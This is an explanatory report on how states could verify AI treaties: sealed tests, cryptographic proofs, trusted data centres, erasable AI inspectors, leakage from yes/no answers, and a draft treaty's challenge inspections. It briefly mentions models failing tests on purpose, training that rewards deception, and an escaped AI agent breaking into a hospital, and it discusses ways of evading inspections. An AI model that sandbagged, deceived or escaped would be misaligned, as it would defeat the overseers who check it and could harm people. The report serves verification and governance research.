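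Small rounding differences are a problem here too, so *TOPLOC*, a method presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations instead of requiring identical results. In its developers' tests on several types of hardware, it caught every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so a closed data centre is a suitable place to use it.

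Building a data centre that both sides trust would be much harder than paying for the chips. Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment, as with the devices for measuring warheads. The working paper suggests repeating the work on several different kinds of trusted machine, with physical monitoring and no outside network connection. The developer would also have to put its weights and its customers' conversations in a building that foreign inspectors helped to design, so it would probably insist that the building be on its own territory and that the machines wipe their memory after each check. No pair of rivals has yet built such a data centre.

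### An AI inspector that is erased afterwards

Repeating a calculation can't show whether the company's training code rewarded deception, because that requires understanding the code. An AI system could read the code inside a protected machine, answer an agreed question and then be erased, so it could not take the company's methods away as a human inspector might. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed a similar role for AI in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). Their system would keep no memory between tasks and have strict limits on what could enter or leave.

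The AI inspector's answer would be a judgement, not a proof, so both sides would have to trust that the AI was competent, did not favour the country or company that built it, and could not be misled by the material it read. They could test it beforehand on practice records, some with planted violations, but it might do worse on real violations.

Using two AI inspectors, one chosen by each side, would reduce the risk of bias. If each misses 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of violations. But if they have the same blind spots, perhaps because they learned from similar data, both could miss the same 10%. The parties would also have to decide what happens when the inspectors disagree.

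An inspected company would find it hard to contest a one-word verdict from an AI. The AI could give the company a full explanation and the inspector only the verdict, so that the company could decide how much to reveal in its defence. Running the AI would cost little, but testing it well enough to satisfy both sides could take years. Today's models can read large amounts of code, but no treaty body or regulator is known to have relied on one in this way.

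### The methods compared

| Method | What it can establish | What the inspector sees | What the parties must trust | Cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | A committed model got a certain result on a committed test | Hashes, software and the agreed result | The processor's maker and the agreed software | 48 times an ordinary graphics chip in the prototype; perhaps 5 times with better hardware | Equipment on sale; a small research prototype |
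| Proof of an answer | A committed model produces a given answer | The question, answer, proof and, in FlashProve, the architecture | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 to 94 times normal chip time for FlashProve | Research prototypes |
| Training records | Declared data and methods produced a declared model | Hashes and whether the checkpoints match | The machine that repeats the training | The share of training repeated, plus storage | Proposals and small experiments |
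| Power and network measurement | A rough estimate of computing and a sign of training | Totals | The meters, and that they cover the whole site | Low | Ordinary instruments; no known use in a treaty |
| Trusted data centre | Recorded work came from a declared model | Whether the samples match | The recording devices, machines and guards | A small share of computing, plus a secure building | Designs |
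| AI inspector | A judgement on an agreed question | The verdict | The AI's competence and neutrality, and its erasure | Low to run, high to test | Proposals |

### How yes-or-no answers leak

An answer of "yes" or "no" may seem harmless, but a series of them can reveal a number almost exactly. Suppose a protected machine holds the imaginary company's training compute, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors know only that the figure lies between 10^25 and 10^27. They ask whether it is above the middle of that range, then above the middle of the half that remains, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 20 answers narrow it by a factor of:

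2^20 = 1,048,576

| Questions asked | Remaining range, in units of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 |
| 1 | 1 to 50.5 |
| 5 | 1 to 4.09 |
| 10 | 3.51 to 3.61 |
| 20 | 3.59997 to 3.60006 |

If the inspectors also knew that the company had used 15 trillion tokens, they could estimate the model's size with the formula C = 6ND. The remaining uncertainty about compute would change that estimate by only about 10 million parameters out of 400 billion. Most of the error would come from the formula, which is approximate.

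A treaty therefore has to limit the number of questions, and it can also restrict how inspectors choose them. If inspectors had to name all 20 thresholds before hearing any answers, the answers would reveal only which of 21 ranges contained the figure. If the treaty allowed just one threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, repeating the question about the same training run would reveal nothing more.

Information theory measures how much a question reveals on average. If the chance of a "yes" is p, the average is:

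H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A question with an even chance of either answer reveals one bit of information, which is why halving the range works so well. If 99% of companies would give the same answer, the question reveals only 0.08 bits on average. Questions about whether a company has broken a rule are usually like this, because most companies will be complying. An unexpected answer reveals much more, but it also exposes the violation the inspectors were looking for.

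The right limit on the number of answers inspectors receive depends on what the company is protecting. A model with 400 billion weights at 16 bits each contains 6.4 trillion bits, so nobody could extract the weights through a few hundred yes-or-no answers. But a single answer, such as whether the company used a particular training method, could reveal a secret worth years of research. The limit also has to apply to all the inspectors together, because they could pool their answers.

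A protected system can leak information through its failures and response times as well as its official answers. Song points out that if a company sometimes can't produce a proof, and the failures depend on hidden calculations, each failure reveals a little about those calculations. A fixed response time would prevent leaks through timing, but every check would take as long as the slowest one.

### Gaps that remain

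None of these methods can find an undeclared computer, just as nuclear accounting missed Iraq's secret programme. A company could pass every sealed test on its declared model while training a different one elsewhere, so inspectors also need to know where the chips are.

Protected hardware can have flaws. In 2025, university researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from processors made by the leading manufacturers. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected. This is a serious weakness for inspections because the inspected party often owns the machine and can open it. The parties could keep the machine in a jointly guarded room, or run each test on machines from several manufacturers.

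Schnabl and colleagues warn that using machines from several manufacturers makes results more reliable but secrets less safe. Suppose the inspected party runs a test on three makes of machine, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised. A false result would have to come from all three, and the chance that all three are compromised is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. But one compromised machine is enough to leak the weights, and the chance of having at least one rises from 5% with a single make to about 14% with three. Using several makes is therefore better suited to testing models whose weights are not very secret.

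Inspectors also need to know that the tested model is the one the company uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. In the attestable audit design, the machine that serves customers is also protected and loads only weights whose hash matches the tested model's. Even a tiny update changes the hash, and a company may update its model often, so the parties would have to agree which updates need a new test. Different instructions, weaker filters or new software tools can also make the same weights more dangerous, so the company would have to commit to the instructions, filters and tools it uses as well.

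Someone still has to decide whether 500 questions about pathogens are the right ones, and whether dangerous answers to 2% of them are acceptable. A sealed test that gives the inspector only the word "pass" can also hide signs that a person reading the answers would notice, such as hints that the model might be failing on purpose. METR uncovered the possible flaw in Anthropic's training in 2025 by asking a follow-up question, which an inspector limited to agreed questions and answers could not have asked.

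## How could rival states inspect each other's AI programmes?

A foreign inspector who can ask follow-up questions may discover a secret training run, but may also pass what they learn to a rival's intelligence service. Nuclear negotiators faced this problem in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left underground tests legal.

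### Why rivals have more to hide

A company may lose money if its training method leaks to a competitor. A leak to a rival government may also strengthen a foreign army, so the company's own government has a reason to keep the method secret even if the company is willing to show it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, manages the relationship with China on AI. In September 2026 he told a House committee that Chinese developers "steal" from American models by distilling them, or training their own models on the answers, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. A government that objects to this is unlikely to let a Chinese inspector read the code used to train an American model, and American export law might require a licence for that.

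Military work may also run on the same chips as commercial work. Daley points out that an inspector checking the size of a training run might ask for chip counts, network layouts and records of use. A rival could learn from these how quickly the country can mobilise computing power in a crisis, where it runs short, and which buildings house secret work.

Disputes between states are also harder to settle than disputes between a regulator and a company. A company that ignores an American subpoena can be taken to court, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement by the UN Security Council.

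### The draft treaty's challenge inspections

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. The book's website has a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about one thirty-sixth of the imaginary company's run. Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

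*Article X* lets the agency carry out challenge inspections when it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The treaty borrows parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its rules for challenge inspections are quite different.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an inspection | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it | A majority of the council must approve it |
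| Deadline for access | Up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country | 24 hours after the agency calls the inspection |
| Inspectors | No citizens of the accusing or accused state | Officials whom both states approve |
| Searches at the exits | Vehicles, but not people or their personal cars | People and vehicles |
| Secrets on site | Managed access, with seven examples | "Absolute care" by the inspectors |
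| Report | The accused state sees a draft and proposes removals; the inspectorate decides | Inspectors pass on only what is "pertinent to the treaty" |
| Less than full access | The state must make every reasonable effort to offer other evidence | No rule in Article X |

The short deadline makes sense. A secret cluster of 16,000 chips like the imaginary company's would reach the draft's limit in less than two days:

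10^24 / (6.4 × 10^18) = 156,000 seconds, or about 43 hours

But 24 hours is long enough to hide a model. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection, the company could send its 800 gigabytes of weights abroad in about 11 minutes and erase the originals. The draft allows officials to watch the site and search anyone leaving, which would stop someone from carrying out a drive but would not prevent a network transfer. Inspectors would probably still find the chips, since moving 16,000 of them in a day would be difficult and conspicuous, but they would have much more trouble establishing what the chips had computed.

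The search rule could cause a confrontation, because the officials searching people at the gate may come from any state that has signed. For example, Chinese officials could search an American engineer's bag outside her office.

If both states must approve the inspectors, the accusing state has some assurance that the team is competent, and the accused state has some protection against spies. But the accused state can also reject everyone who understands AI training. The agency must maintain lists of approved inspectors, which would help if governments agree on the names before a dispute begins. If the agency's own analysts prompted the inspection, no accusing state would be involved to object to a weak team.

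The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, nearly three times what the United States asked for in 1963. That is plenty to follow up good tips but far too few for a search. If a country had 400 buildings that could hold a secret cluster, 20 random visits would have only a 5% chance of finding it. The agency would therefore depend on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers. The draft cancels any contract that would stop whistleblowers from reporting a violation and requires states to offer them asylum. An AI company might lose more secrets through a whistleblower than through an inspection, although the whistleblower's report must be credible and made in good faith.

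### Who decides what is pertinent?

Article X requires the agency's information division to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets and other confidential information". This covers almost everything a state might want to hide, but the article does not set levels of secrecy like the OPCW's or set out the consequences for an inspector who leaks.

The treaty's pertinence test seems to let the inspectors decide what is pertinent, and it gives the inspected state no chance to comment on a draft. The test also fails in the most dangerous cases. The treaty would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. If inspectors found a laboratory working on a forbidden technique that made training ten times cheaper, the best evidence of the violation would be a description of the technique. That description would be pertinent, so the inspectors would pass it to a council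 of 15 governments. A better rule would let the inspectors report the violation to the council but keep the technical details within a small expert panel.

Article X does not mention managed access either. Even careful inspectors will remember what they saw, so a state has good reason to prefer covering a screen to relying on their discretion. The draft has stronger safeguards for training runs that a state declares in advance. Under *Article IV*, states must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and hand over all the training code, but the agency's staff examine the data under supervision, with access logs and protection against copying. If the staff do not get enough access, the agency can forbid the run. This is a sensible penalty for withholding information, because the developer can keep its secret by giving up the run, and nobody has to guess what it was hiding.

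The agency may tell other states about a declared run only if it finds a violation, and it must then give all of them enough information to judge for themselves. *Article IX* also provides for embedded auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI research organisations. Under the same article, the agency should keep sensitive information out of its reports as far as possible.

### Tests at the agency's own buildings

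*Article XIII* allows the agency to test declared models at its own facilities or in data centres it monitors. Other states may learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results. They cannot use a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. The agency would therefore see far more than it shares with other governments, which gives the same protection as redaction.

Storing many countries' models in one place would make the agency a target for every capable intelligence service. The treaty's training limit would keep new models well behind today's best, but the draft separately allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models (post-training), so the agency could apparently end up holding the weights of today's strongest models. Testing those models in a monitored data centre in their own country would be safer, but Article XIII does not say who chooses the location.

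Its widest exception lets the Director-General share detailed information with governments or the public if this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". The drafters consider advanced AI a threat to everyone's survival, so a Director-General who agreed with them could justify almost any disclosure. By contrast, the OPCW cannot even change a document's classification without the written consent of the state that supplied it. The council could dismiss a reckless Director-General, but only by a two-thirds majority and after the information had been disclosed.

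### After a refusal

Article X requires states to grant access but specifies no consequence for refusal. The drafting notes in *Article XI Dispute Resolution* give a state five days to answer a request for clarification, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. Five days may still be too long, because the secret cluster could perform 2.8 × 10^24 operations in that time, nearly three times the limit. The council can recommend sanctions and refer the dispute to the United Nations.

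A more dangerous option in the draft is *Article XII*, which lets one state take "Protective Actions" against another's AI activities until the agency certifies that those activities have stopped. Other parties must not treat such actions as aggression, which suggests that the actions could include force. A state that refused an inspection to protect its military secrets might look much like one hiding a forbidden model. The American and British governments treated gaps in Iraq's records as proof of weapons, and the draft does little to prevent a similar mistake. A clause like paragraph 42 of the chemical weapons rules would help, because it would oblige an innocent state to offer other evidence before anyone acted on its refusal.

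MIRI researchers published a fuller version of the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its technological lead under the plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

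### Rival inspectors or an international body?

States can inspect each other directly or have an international body do it. Two teams compared these arrangements at a research event in April 2026, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The table combines figures from *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, and *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues. The multilateral numbers are calculated from their percentages.

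| Who carries out the check | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| A separate body | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

Two states can easily arrange to visit each other, but dozens of states would need hundreds of such arrangements. The pattern may therefore reflect convenience more than which inspectors work better. Direct inspection protects confidentiality better in that only one foreign government learns the secret, and that government knows the other side could retaliate for a leak. An international body has staff from many countries, so more governments could learn the secret, but its findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda.

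International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation, but only 21 of all 99 mechanisms in the database. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credibility matters when one state accuses another. Thirteen cases are too few to prove much, and the database records which mechanisms agreements provided for, not whether they worked. For example, the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections would count even though no state appears to have used them.

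Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start with a new international body, whose permanent monitoring network would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. This would avoid a weakness of the draft treaty, under which a state that suspects a great power must find seven other council members willing to vote for an inspection.

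Any of these inspectorates could struggle to hire staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A laboratory's competitors would be eager to hire an inspector who had just studied its training code.

### National records and narrow reports

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it began. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not alter unnoticed. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive only narrow reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if the figures did not match. The two governments would also agree in advance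 on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

In most cases this would keep foreign inspectors away from the code and the weights. But even narrow reports can reveal a lot. The imaginary company's training run took 65 days, so a quarterly report might arrive after the model was finished. Weekly reports would give more warning but also show when the company started and stopped its experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and analyse the stored data again years later with better AI.

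Daley therefore wants the system to be "filterable". The inspected state should be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and disclosed, and experts should test how much a rival could learn by combining repeated reports with other data. He says it is conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government. Some information will leak under any design, and no agreement can control what a country's spies infer from other sources.

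Daley also describes how the negotiations could go wrong. If a state restricts access because it fears spying, the other side can't be sure it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand more certainty, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. To slow this cycle, Daley suggests that both countries test possible ways of cheating before they negotiate, and publish the conclusions but not the methods. A similar group of scientists spent two decades on methods for checking a nuclear test ban, which would be far too long for AI.

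### Physical access or better technology

MIRI's researchers think governments could start with the inspectors they have. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher (2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for technology that isn't ready. For example, if nobody trusts a meter's readings of a cluster's activity, inspectors could stay in the building. This is quicker than waiting for new hardware, but governments would be most exposed at the start, when they trust each other least.

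The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would rely more on machines. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimated that if states made a serious effort, they could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years by installing special-purpose verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about politics and technology, which makes this conclusion more encouraging than if they had made optimistic ones. They expected severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

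Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, prefers code to human inspectors because both sides can check what information the code will keep, which is impossible with a person's memory. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. But Harack warns that the commercial hardware used in such tests was not designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China. That hardware may be secure enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets.

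A treaty would probably need site visits to find undeclared chips, as well as hardware that records what the declared chips compute. It could start with visits to count chips, which reveal relatively little sensitive information.

### How far the nuclear precedent applies

Baker makes a strong case that states could accept AI inspections, since they accepted similar ones during the Cold War. Nearly all states have disclosed where their civil nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The two countries allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles first and of the more sensitive long-range missiles later. In Baker's review, the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations that came to light, though undiscovered violations would not be in the record.

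His argument applies only to training on thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on developing secure, affordable ways to check the chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would also need to set up a modest inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly after a crisis.

One Cold War arrangement shows how much inspection rival states will tolerate. For 13 years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. They didn't need to see how the missiles were made, because a missile is large and has to leave through the gate. AI is harder to inspect because the owner of a finished model can send it out over a cable and make unlimited copies.

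A data centre is also much harder to divide into secret and open parts. Suppose the imaginary company's government says 4,000 of the 16,000 chips do intelligence work and are off limits. In 65 days, those chips could perform 9 × 10^24 operations, nine times the draft treaty's limit, and from the outside this would look the same as permitted work.

AI methods also change quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 chemical weapons rules still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit could produce abilities that had previously needed eight times as much computing. Models can also gain new abilities without further training by doing more computation when they answer.

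Competitors may discover an AI training method for themselves within a year or two, whereas a warhead's design can remain valuable for decades. A state might therefore let inspectors read the full records of a training run after a delay. The inspection would come too late to prevent a violation, but a government that expected inspectors to read its records would have to take more care.

The biggest obstacle may be that the two sides want different things. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because neither superpower expected to win a war. If a country believes a lead in AI will give it lasting dominance, it has little reason to warn its rival before each training run. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and his proposal assumes neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

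### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China began talking about AI risks in 2023. Formal talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and wanted to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that China naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two countries nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

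In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions inspections. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

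Bessent was a little more specific on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do this without showing each other any models, and would have good reason to withhold the most dangerous test questions.

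Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not say how either country would check this. Checking could require access to military command systems, which governments would be especially reluctant to open to a rival. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it could rent in other countries.

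Trump's position is unclear. On the day he met Xi, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons and would work together on sensible rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. His first statement seems to rule out an international inspectorate, but perhaps not a bilateral agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two governments scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

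Even the incident channel will need rules on secrecy. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that both governments must first require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when to tell each other. American state laws are much too slow for this. They can give developers days to report an incident, and an escaped AI agent could do serious damage in China in that time.

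Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China would want to know how it got in and how to stop it. Answering could reveal an unpatched weakness and what the model can do, both of which the United States would normally hide from China. But if the United States said too little, China might not know whether the break-in was an accident or an attack.
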